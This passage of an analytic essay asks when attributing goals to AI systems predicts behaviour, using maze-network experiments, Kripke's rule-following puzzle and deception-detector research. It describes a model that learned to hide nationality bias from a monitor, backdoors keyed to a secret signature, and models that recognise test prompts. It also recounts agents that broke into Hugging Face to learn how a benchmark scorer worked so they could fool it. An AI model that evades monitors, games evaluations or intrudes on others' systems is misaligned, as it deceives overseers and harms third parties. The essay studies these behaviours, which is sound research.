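| Behavior to predict | Scripts (ROTE) | Goals and beliefs (AutoToM) | Asking a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted characters in a grid, several moves ahead | 52.2% | 20.2% | 34.0% |
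| Human players in the same grid, several moves ahead | 32.9% | 15.6% | 17.6% |
| A simulated household assistant, next action | 53.7% | 5.0% | 33.3% |

The scripts easily beat AutoToM, the goal-based method, but AutoToM barely worked, so the comparison is more informative about that program's difficulties than about goals. Random guessing would be right about 16.7% of the time on the grid, which has six possible actions, and 5.3% of the time in the household, which has 19. AutoToM did no better than guessing with the human players or the household assistant. The table shows its best results. With two of the three language models that Jha and colleagues tried, it scored zero on everything.

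The choice of tasks also helped the scripts. Most of the ten kinds of behavior in the grid were routines such as patrolling the walls, and only three involved searching for the best route to a target. People who predicted the human players did better than ROTE when a player was moving all the pink blocks to a corner, but worse when a player was repeatedly tracing an L shape. The people had seen three extra examples of each player's behavior, which may have helped them. ROTE's programs can also contain goals. One of its scripts for the household assistant amounts to bringing toys to chairs.

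Still, two of the findings count against common arguments for goals. First, the scripts transferred to new surroundings. After watching a character for 20 steps in one grid, ROTE predicted its moves in a different grid better than the other methods did, without seeing the character act there. "Patrol counterclockwise" applies in any room, so a policy model can cover new situations if someone writes it in general enough terms. Second, scripts made long predictions faster. ROTE took a while to find its programs but could then run them almost instantly, while AutoToM had to reason about goals again at every step. Observers can predict quickly from a goal only if they already have a fast planner, as the listener in Dennett's story does.

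*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test whose results favored goals. The test simulated pedestrians who walk to one of 24 places, such as a café they like, and who sometimes wrongly believe that a place is closed. One network had to estimate each pedestrian's desires and beliefs, then predict the destination from those estimates and the path so far. It predicted destinations better than a network that used the same past and present paths without estimating desires or beliefs.

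The simulated pedestrians did act on desires and beliefs, so the test was bound to suit a model built that way. Doering and colleagues also trained a network to estimate the same desires and beliefs but let it predict the destination without using those estimates. It did about as well as the network that had to use them. Learning about desires and beliefs therefore improved the predictions, even though the final prediction didn't need to depend on them.

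### Fewer links between causes and effects

A hidden variable can also simplify a model by standing between many causes and many effects. The psychologist Neal Miller's example was thirst in rats. Going without water, eating dry food and receiving an injection of salt solution all make a rat drink more, press a lever for water more often, and put up with more bitter quinine in the water. Linking each of the three causes directly to each of the three effects takes nine links. If every cause acts through thirst, the model needs only six, three into thirst and three out of it. In general, m causes and n effects need m × n direct links, but only m + n links through one variable. This saves no links with two causes and two effects, but with ten of each it reduces the number from 100 to 20.

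Assuming a single hidden variable also leads to a prediction. If the links are simple multipliers and an injection raises drinking twice as much as dry food does, it should also raise lever-pressing twice as much. Nine separate links wouldn't imply this, because each could have any value. So the hidden variable isn't only a convenience, since an experiment could show that no single variable can account for the results.

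Sober applies the idea to experiments in which a low-ranking chimpanzee competes for food with a dominant one. The low-ranking chimp tends to go for food that a solid barrier hides from its rival, but not for food behind a transparent barrier. It also prefers food that the experimenters hid while the rival was away, or while a different dominant chimp was watching instead of the rival. The low-ranking chimp is itself an observer, and it might predict what its rival will do from rules about behavior or from beliefs about what the rival has seen.

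Sober compares two models of the low-ranking chimp. The first has six adjustable numbers, a pair of probabilities for each of three conditions (solid barriers, transparent barriers and no rival). The second has only two, the probability that the chimp takes food it believes its rival has seen and the probability that it takes food it believes its rival hasn't seen. On Akaike's method, the six-number model scores better only if it makes the data more than e⁴, or about 55, times as probable as the two-number model does. To get this result, Sober has to assume that the physical set-up completely determines what the chimp believes.

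Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, objects that a variable can unify the cases without being mental. A chimp might group them by whether its rival has a direct line of gaze to the food, without a concept of seeing. If so, its rules about behavior are as unified as beliefs about minds would be, and the difference in the number of parameters disappears.

Sober later proposed a more demanding experiment, which Andrews discusses. Chimps can steal food through a clear or an opaque tunnel, and through a noisy or a quiet trapdoor. Suppose 60% choose the opaque tunnel and 60% choose the quiet trapdoor. If the two choices come from unrelated rules, about 36% should make both. If both come from one belief about whether the competitor will notice, the share could be as high as 60%. Andrews replies that "detection" would link the choices just as well. A chimp could learn to avoid being detected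 in the sense that litmus paper detects acid, which doesn't require a mind.

This seems right to me, and it limits how far counting links can support goal attributions. The count can support a single variable that connects the sight of cheese, its smell and its usual location with running, digging and climbing, but it doesn't require us to call that variable a desire. Some of the remaining dispute is about names. Andrews notes that Penn and Povinelli, long-standing skeptics about mind-reading in chimps, came to accept that using any variable that groups such different cues by their common mental cause would qualify as mind-reading. The label matters when it leads people to expect more than the links they counted, for instance that an animal will find a new means to the same end.

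### Neat goals that predict badly

Sometimes this extra expectation is wrong. Scott Alexander's essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a robot that rolls forward, scans its surroundings with a camera, and fires a laser at anything that looks blue enough. An observer would conclude that it wants to rid the world of blue objects.

In a room where a gray projector produces a blue hologram, a robot that wanted less blue would destroy the projector, but this robot keeps firing at the hologram. If someone approaches with a lens that inverts colors, the robot does nothing to stop them, and with the lens in place it starts shooting yellow objects. Adding a module with human-level intelligence and explaining holograms to it doesn't change the robot's behavior, because the module doesn't control the laser. A one-sentence description of the program predicts all of this correctly, while the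 goal of reducing blue gives the wrong prediction in each case.

A more complicated goal would fit the robot's behavior, such as removing whatever its current visual system registers as blue, except when holograms are involved. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve. A commenter suggested a less contrived account, in which the robot believes that the world is a flat grid of colored cells, expects its laser to change a cell's color, and dislikes blue cells. That robot would behave the same way, but a description of its beliefs and goal is no shorter than the program.

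The robot is imaginary, but trained networks provide similar cases. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. Mini and colleagues then placed it anywhere in the maze and looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverged.

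"It wants the cheese" correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. "It wants the top-right corner" did much worse, since the mouse ignored the cheese in at most 28.6%. A formula that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was far from the corner, or when it was far, in steps or in a straight line, from the point where the routes separated. The straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. A good planner would ignore that distance, since the mouse can't walk through walls. The behavior looks more like an approach triggered by seeing cheese nearby.

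The formula predicts the mouse's choices better than either simple goal does, but it still involves goals. It predicts which of two places the mouse will head for, and the observer has to work out the route. Mini and colleagues describe the network as having several goals that depend on context, while Belrose and Pope might prefer to call them habits. Both descriptions are consistent with the formula, and on this evidence neither predicts the mouse's choices better than the other.

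### Altering the system

The two descriptions should differ in what they imply about the network's insides, but behavior alone is weak evidence about those. Gamboa (2023), in *On Cognitive Modeling and Other Minds*, discusses the philosopher Carrie Figdor's argument that fruit flies make decisions, because a mathematical model of human decision-making also fits data from flies. Gamboa replies that a good fit to behavior is not, on its own, strong evidence for any particular cognitive process, since different processes can produce the same data. Researchers can get stronger evidence if they can change a suspected cause and see what happens.

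Mini and colleagues examined a layer of the maze network whose activity forms 128 grids of numbers, each laid out like a small map of the maze. In eleven of these grids, high values marked the location of the cheese. They replaced these eleven with the corresponding grids from other mazes. This changed the network's most likely move at the deciding point in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

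They could also redirect the mouse by raising a single number out of 32,768, which often sent it to the matching part of the maze, even past the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. In 13-by-13 mazes, changing one grid gave the mouse an average probability of 0.647 per step of following the direct route to the chosen square. Changing all eleven grids raised this to 0.695. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

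A policy model that predicts moves from pictures of mazes would have missed these results, because the pictures stayed the same. The hypothesis that certain numbers inside the network mark its destination predicted them fairly well. In this case, knowing about an internal target provided information that no record of the network's ordinary behavior contained.

It is less clear whether the target is a *goal*. Numbers that mark the cheese's location are closer to a belief about where it is than to a desire for it. Mini and colleagues recorded how the network's activity changed when they added cheese to a maze, then subtracted this difference while the network was running. The mouse often ignored the cheese, much as if they had hidden it. But adding the difference a second time didn't make the mouse more likely to go to the cheese. Adding another pattern made the mouse more likely to head for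 the top-right corner, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to go there. If either pattern were a simple motive with adjustable strength, adding it and subtracting it should have opposite effects.

Later work has found related structure in language models. Arghal and colleagues extracted plans as well as maps from the internal activity of their maze-solving model. The model therefore contains information about its plan, but showing that it acts on this information requires an intervention. They also mention a network trained on the board game Othello, whose internal representation of the board does affect the moves it predicts. This is again evidence of an internal belief more than of an internal goal.

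Giving a system more time to plan is a different kind of change, and the two-room mouse shows why a goal could help predict the effects of that change. The short-sighted mouse values crumbs at 0.2 and cheese at 1, while another short-sighted mouse values both at 1. Crossing earns nothing, so each mouse stays in whichever room it is in, and their policies are identical.

If both mice now plan two steps ahead, the mouse that prefers cheese crosses, because staying with the crumbs earns 0.4, while crossing and then eating cheese earns 1. The other mouse stays, because staying earns 2 and crossing earns 1. An observer with a complete policy for the original mice could not have predicted which one would move, but an observer who knew their goals could have. This again assumes that the mouse's planning is separate from what it wants. In the hospital planner, more search leads to endless cleaning,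 so an observer who thought it wanted to avoid lawsuits would have predicted the wrong change.

Giving an agent better information provides the same kind of test. If a robot takes a long route because its map is wrong, correcting the map should shorten the route if the robot is trying to reach its destination, but may change nothing if it is following a fixed list of turns. Doering and colleagues built their network to allow such tests on a modeled pedestrian. When they marked a place as closed in the pedestrian's estimated beliefs, the predicted probability of going there fell, though not in a simple way. When they changed the pedestrian's preferences to favor another activity, the predicted destinations shifted to places that offered it. The network that predicted about as well without estimating beliefs and desires has no comparable setting to change. But these edits change the observer's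 model, so they are informative about real people only if people's beliefs and desires are separate in the way the simulation assumed.

The effects of further training are the hardest to predict from a policy. For example, two tiny networks might each multiply their input by two weights, a and b. In one, both weights are 1. In the other, a is 4 and b is 1/4. They give the same output for every input, so they have the same policy. But a small training step changes the product of the weights by an amount proportional to a² + b², which is 2 for the first network and about 16 for the second. The same training step therefore changes the second network's behavior about eight times as much.

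A goal alone wouldn't reveal this difference either, but goal-like quantities can help an observer who also has a model of how training changes them. Brown and Young modeled their maze agents' hidden scores in this way to predict what agents would prefer after training on a second object. Even a complete list of an agent's choices after training on the first object would not have shown how training on the second would change those choices.

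## Whether predictions that are never tested give a goal attribution content

Many of the predictions people draw from goals will never be tested. Nobody wants to offer an advanced AI system a real chance to escape, and developers retire most systems after trying only a few of the possible changes to them. According to the no-content claim, two attributions that give the same predictions for everything that will ever happen don't differ, and choosing between them is pointless.

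The claim has strange results in simple cases. Suppose two glasses, one ordinary and one toughened, sit in a cupboard and never fall before someone melts them down. Most people would still say that the ordinary glass was more fragile, and they could point to a difference in how the factory made the two. The claim is attractive because a prediction that is never tested can't be shown to be wrong. Anyone can safely say "It wants to win, but would want to lose if the board had a million squares" if nobody will ever build that board.

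Some predictions also go untested because people believe them. Engineers who conclude that a bridge would collapse under a 60-tonne truck put up a sign, and no such truck crosses. If their prediction had no content, they would have had no reason to put up the sign. Developers who keep an AI system away from the controls of a power station because they think it would misuse them are also acting on a prediction that goes untested as a result.

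### What the frog is snapping at

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about frogs that snap at flies. Where frogs live, small black dots in the air are usually flies, so a frog that aims at black dots eats as well as one that aims at flies. Natural selection can't favor either frog, and Fodor thought this was a serious objection to the theory.

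As goal reductionists, Belrose and Pope think Fodor was wrong to assume that the frog has a perfectly precise goal. In their view, evolution only has to produce frogs that behave well in all the situations they are likely to encounter, and training only has to do the same for AI systems. They think a system that behaves this well is aimed at the right things in every sense that matters in practice.

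This is a good answer if someone knows which situations are likely, but nobody knows this in advance. What counts as likely also depends on how often people use the system. If an AI model behaves badly in a kind of situation that comes up once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has only about a 1% chance of including one. A million conversations with users will include about ten. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that it is an open question which of a system's habits will dominate in situations unlike its training. People who disagree about whether a system wants flies or black dots are often disagreeing about this question.

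Suppose someone flicks lead pellets past two frogs, and one ignores them while the other snaps at them. The frogs would have differed in this way even if nobody had tested them, much as the two glasses did. But the snapping doesn't show whether the second frog wants black dots or wants flies and mistakes the pellets for them. More pellets won't help, because both accounts predict a snap every time.

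### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke made a more radical case that there may be no fact about such things, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, the person says 125. A skeptic objects that by "plus" the person has always meant another function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

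If so, the person should have answered 5. Every sum the person has ever done fits both functions.

This resembles the grue problem, but the skeptic's question is different. With grue, the unexamined emerald has a color, and the difficulty is predicting it. Kripke's skeptic grants the person full knowledge of their past behavior and thoughts, asks which of these facts makes it true that they meant plus, and argues that none does. The person might reply that adding means counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them all together. The skeptic can answer that by "count" the person may always have meant "quount", which agrees with counting only for small heaps.

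The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains why the argument extends to desires and intentions. Only some outcomes satisfy a desire to smoke a particular cigar, just as only some answers are right given what "plus" means. The same is true of goals. If no fact determines whether someone means plus or quus, it is hard to see what could determine whether a player wants to win on every board or only on boards less than 57 squares wide.

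An obvious reply is that the person was disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked, and so meant plus, because someone who meant quus would have been disposed to answer 5. Kripke raised three objections to this reply.

One problem is that a person's dispositions cover only finitely many sums. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before hearing the end of them, so quus could agree with plus on every sum the person can do and differ only on the rest. Kripke rejected the reply that the person would still give the right sum with a much larger brain and a much longer life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* reports his answer that nobody has any idea what such a person would do, and that they might go insane. If we add that the person carries out their original intention, we assume what the skeptic asked us to find.

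The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also cover cases that can't happen. A glass on Earth would break if struck near Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian, another philosopher, pointed out that the glass could be just the same there as it is here, but a person who could add the enormous numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain, the person would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody concludes from this that the person has the potential to become world champion.

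Kripke also objected that people make systematic mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. If what people mean is whatever they are disposed to answer, then 28 is the right answer to the question as this person understands it, and they have made no mistake.

Kripke's remaining objection, which he considered the most basic, is that what a person means by "plus" determines what they *should* answer, while a disposition determines only what they *would* answer. This objection matters less for goals that an observer uses only to predict behavior. The problem of mistakes matters more, because an observer who says that a system tried to reach a goal and failed needs some way to distinguish the goal from what the system did.

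### What a network's weights settle

A trained network's dispositions are more complete than those of Kripke's adder. Its weights, the numbers adjusted in training, determine an output for every input it can take, given the rules of arithmetic. (For a language model, the output is a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word.) With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens each. People will never run more than a tiny share of them, but the output for each one is determined without our having to imagine a bigger network or a longer life.

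Even if nobody has run a network on some input, there is a right answer about what it would output, just as two large numbers have a product even if nobody has multiplied them. So if two goal attributions predict different outputs for an input the network can take, at most one of the predictions is correct, whether or not anyone runs that input. This refutes the claim that such predictions give a goal attribution no content.

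In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's argument to language models. They object to appeals to dispositions by asking how anyone knows that a model has a disposition to add rather than to "quadd". That is a good question about evidence, but it doesn't show that there is no fact to find, and they found one themselves. Models that got nearly every sum right for numbers as long as those in their training collapsed on longer numbers. The prediction that these models would correctly add numbers of any length was false before anyone tested them on longer ones, and would have been false if nobody had.

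The weights determine no output for inputs that are too long for the network to take, so Kripke's problem that dispositions are finite returns. If two attributions differ only about such inputs, the no-content claim is right about them, at least until someone proposes a definite way to extend the network.

Examining the weights also doesn't solve the problem of mistakes. A model that fails on long sums might be adding and making errors, or it might be correctly computing some other function that agrees with addition only for short numbers. Both descriptions fit all its outputs. Barman and colleagues suggest looking at how it fails. If a model has learned the rule, its accuracy should decline gradually as the numbers get longer and slips accumulate. For example, if it gets each digit wrong 1% of the time, it will be right on about 90% of ten-digit answers and 82% of twenty-digit answers. A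 sudden collapse would suggest a different function. They also examined six remedies from earlier research. Many let models handle longer numbers, but none removed the collapse. This is sensible evidence about how a model works, though it depends on an assumption about what errors a real adder would make.

Kripke thought that the problem arises for any machine. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, explains the argument using "nultiplication", which gives the product of two numbers if they are below some enormous N, and zero otherwise. A machine malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and physics doesn't determine what a lump of metal is supposed to do. The same event can be a malfunction if the machine is running one program and correct operation if it is running another. So we can't show that a calculator multiplies rather than nultiplies by saying that it would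 always give the product if it didn't malfunction.

We can identify a calculator's malfunctions by appealing to what its designers intended, and the same is true of an AI system's hardware. Engineers built the chips to multiply and add the numbers in the network, so if a chip overheats and returns garbage, that is a malfunction and not evidence of the network's goal. But no engineer designed that goal. The CoinRun agent's developers intended it to get the coin, so by their standard it malfunctions when it runs past one. If we instead judge it as an agent whose goal is to reach the right-hand end, it is working correctly. We can therefore use the designers' intentions to tell which outputs count as the network's own, but not to tell which of those outputs are mistakes.

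Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that a small addition to the standard account of physical computation answers Kripke without circularity. Even if this is right, it determines only which function a machine computes, which doesn't determine the goal, as we saw with the mouse that might love cheese or hate it.

The philosopher David Lewis proposed one way to settle it. Adding means doing the same thing however large the numbers get, while quadding means switching at some point. Lewis thought that if nothing in the person corresponds to a switch, the person means plus. On this view, simplicity helps make an attribution true, whereas a simplicity prior only guides an observer's guess. Boghossian doubts that a single notion of naturalness could cover both physical properties, like being green, and mathematical functions. Lewis's idea seems more promising for networks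 than for people, since researchers can look for the switch. If a network's internal activity changes when the coin is away from the wall, and this change causes it to ignore the coin, that counts against describing it as a coin-seeker that happens to fail.

### Three kinds of untested prediction

Some predictions are about inputs that people could run but haven't. For example, an observer might predict that a model will refuse to help with a certain fraud when asked in Portuguese, which nobody has tried. The claim that untested predictions give a goal attribution no content is weakest here, since the model's output is already determined and checking it takes a few seconds.

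Other predictions are about situations that testing can't reproduce, such as what a system would do if it were sure that nobody was testing it. The weights still determine the output probabilities for every input that such a situation could produce. If testers copied one of those inputs exactly, the network would give the same probabilities as in the real situation, because the input is its only source of information about the situation. But testers often can't produce the input. For example, a model might misbehave only when its prompt contains a message signed with a secret key. Testers without the key could run prompts for many years and never see the misbehavior, even though the weights already determine it.

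Real situations can contain evidence that is almost as hard to fake. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) asked several Google models whether they would be likely to encounter certain prompts in real use. Some prompts came from MASK, a set of tests that puts models under pressure to lie, and others from real users of a software tool. Every model except Gemma rated most groups of the MASK prompts much less plausible than the real ones. When asked to guess the job of the person behind a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often guessed AI safety researcher or AI engineer for the MASK prompts, but rarely for the real ones.

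These answers show that the model has information about whether a prompt is realistic, but they don't prove that it uses that information during the test itself, because the question may have drawn its attention to it. The prediction "it would lie if it thought the situation was real" also doesn't specify a set of inputs until someone can say which inputs make the model think so. If there is no clear fact about what the model believes when given some inputs, there is no clear fact about whether the prediction applies to them.

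No single input to the present network could settle a prediction about a change to the system. The two short-sighted mice described earlier, for example, differ only after someone lets them plan further ahead. Such a prediction has a settled answer if it describes the change precisely enough. Doubling a chess program's search time has a definite result, as does training a network further on given examples, in a given order, with a given random seed. If the prediction leaves the seed open, it can still be about the share of training runs that would turn out a certain way.

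The prediction "If it were much more intelligent, it would seize power" is much less definite. There are many ways to make a network more intelligent, and they could produce systems that want different things. This is like asking what Kripke's adder would do with a brain the size of the universe. The prediction still has some meaning, but to give it definite content, someone has to say which changes they mean or claim that nearly all of them would lead to the same result.

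### Reflex and strategy

Untested situations matter even for labels that seem to describe only what a system has just done. Smith and colleagues asked how researchers could check a deception detector, a method meant to reveal when an AI system is being strategically deceptive. Researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest to do this. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to accomplish something. This excludes a stick insect, which misleads birds without trying to.

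They give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out and plays. Perhaps it wants its owner to believe that it needs the toilet, or perhaps it has just learned that whining opens doors. Both explanations fit the whining, but they differ in what the dog would do if its owner were clearly skeptical. A dog that keeps whining has probably learned a habit, while one that tries something else may be keeping track of what its owner believes. Saying that the dog is trying to deceive its owner is therefore a claim about how it would respond to skepticism, even if the owner is never skeptical.

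The same is true of a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. Smith and colleagues think it is probably just carrying out a trained response. One could test this by having Alice announce that she always believes the opposite of what the model says. The model should then tell her the truth if it wanted her to have false beliefs, but keep giving wrong answers if it has only learned a response to her name.

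A harder case is a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to summarize loan applications. Its reward favored applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalized any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavored countries in more critical language, which the monitor did not detect. It might have been planning to conceal its reasons, or it might just have had a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a reflex, because the training was so narrow, but they say that finding out would take a real investigation. One test would be to tell the model that the monitor is gone. A planner would no longer have a reason to avoid naming the country, whereas a reflex would probably continue. This test assumes that the model understands and believes the message.

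In many of Smith and colleagues' examples, it is hard to tell what the model believes. In one MASK prompt, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the president whether classified documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer and added stage directions, including "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight." MASK would label this dishonest, but an author who writes a lying character isn't lying to the reader. When Smith and colleagues told the model it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself, it almost always dropped the character.

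Smith and colleagues also told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. This time the model was very hard to persuade otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, which suggests that it wasn't just following an instruction persistently. Smith and colleagues think the prompt may have changed what the model believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was false but honest.

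They conclude that such labels are at best difficult to assign and at worst may be underdetermined for current language models. The difference matters for the no-content claim. If a label is only difficult to assign, there is a fact that more experiments could uncover. If even all the model's outputs together would not determine its beliefs and goals, no further prompt will help, and researchers need either evidence from inside the model or a narrower label. "It changes its story depending on what the listener already knows" is narrower than "it intends to deceive", and the weights determine whether it is true for any specified set of prompts. The narrower label also covers much of what people fear about strategic deception.

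### Why the agents broke into Hugging Face

A case from 2026 shows why such a distinction can matter. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported OpenAI's early account that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the benchmark. In August, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research. In it, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked.

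One reason is that the agents already had the answers. Each task asked an agent to retrieve a secret string by exploiting a particular flaw in some software. The agents had worked out how the benchmark generated the strings and could produce the right one for any task. They could have passed by submitting these strings, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. Given that belief, another copy of the answers would have been of little use to them, but details of the scorer might have shown them how to fool it.

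The agents' written reasoning is more direct evidence. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The systems classified 97 of the agents as expressing interest in the scorer and 89 as expressing interest in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts, so at least 86 must have expressed both. They classified the primary motive as learning about the scorer for around 60% of the agents and finding solutions or records for roughly 30%. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and they point out that an agent might have wanted the records in order to learn about the scorer.

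When an agent has two motives, calling one primary is largely a claim about what the agent would have done if it could have satisfied only one. If someone had handed it the scorer's code, an agent that mainly wanted to understand the scorer should have lost interest in Hugging Face, while one that mainly wanted solutions should have kept going. If a server had held the code but no solutions, only the first agent should have attacked it. Nobody ran either test during the incident. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run one afterward because about 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that they had no access to. According to OpenAI, its own researchers could no longer use the model either.

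Even if nobody ever runs that model again, its weights determined how each agent would have responded to receiving the scorer's code at any point in its run, at least as a set of probabilities. The two accounts of the model's main motive can therefore disagree about those responses, contrary to the no-content claim, even if they never predict different actual events. Which account is right also matters for future tests, if similar training produces similar motives. Keeping solutions off the internet should help against agents that want solutions, but would do little to stop agents that want to understand the scorer. Truthfully telling the latter how the scorer worked might have been more effective, although an agent that learned it only had to submit the string would probably have cheated without breaking into anything.
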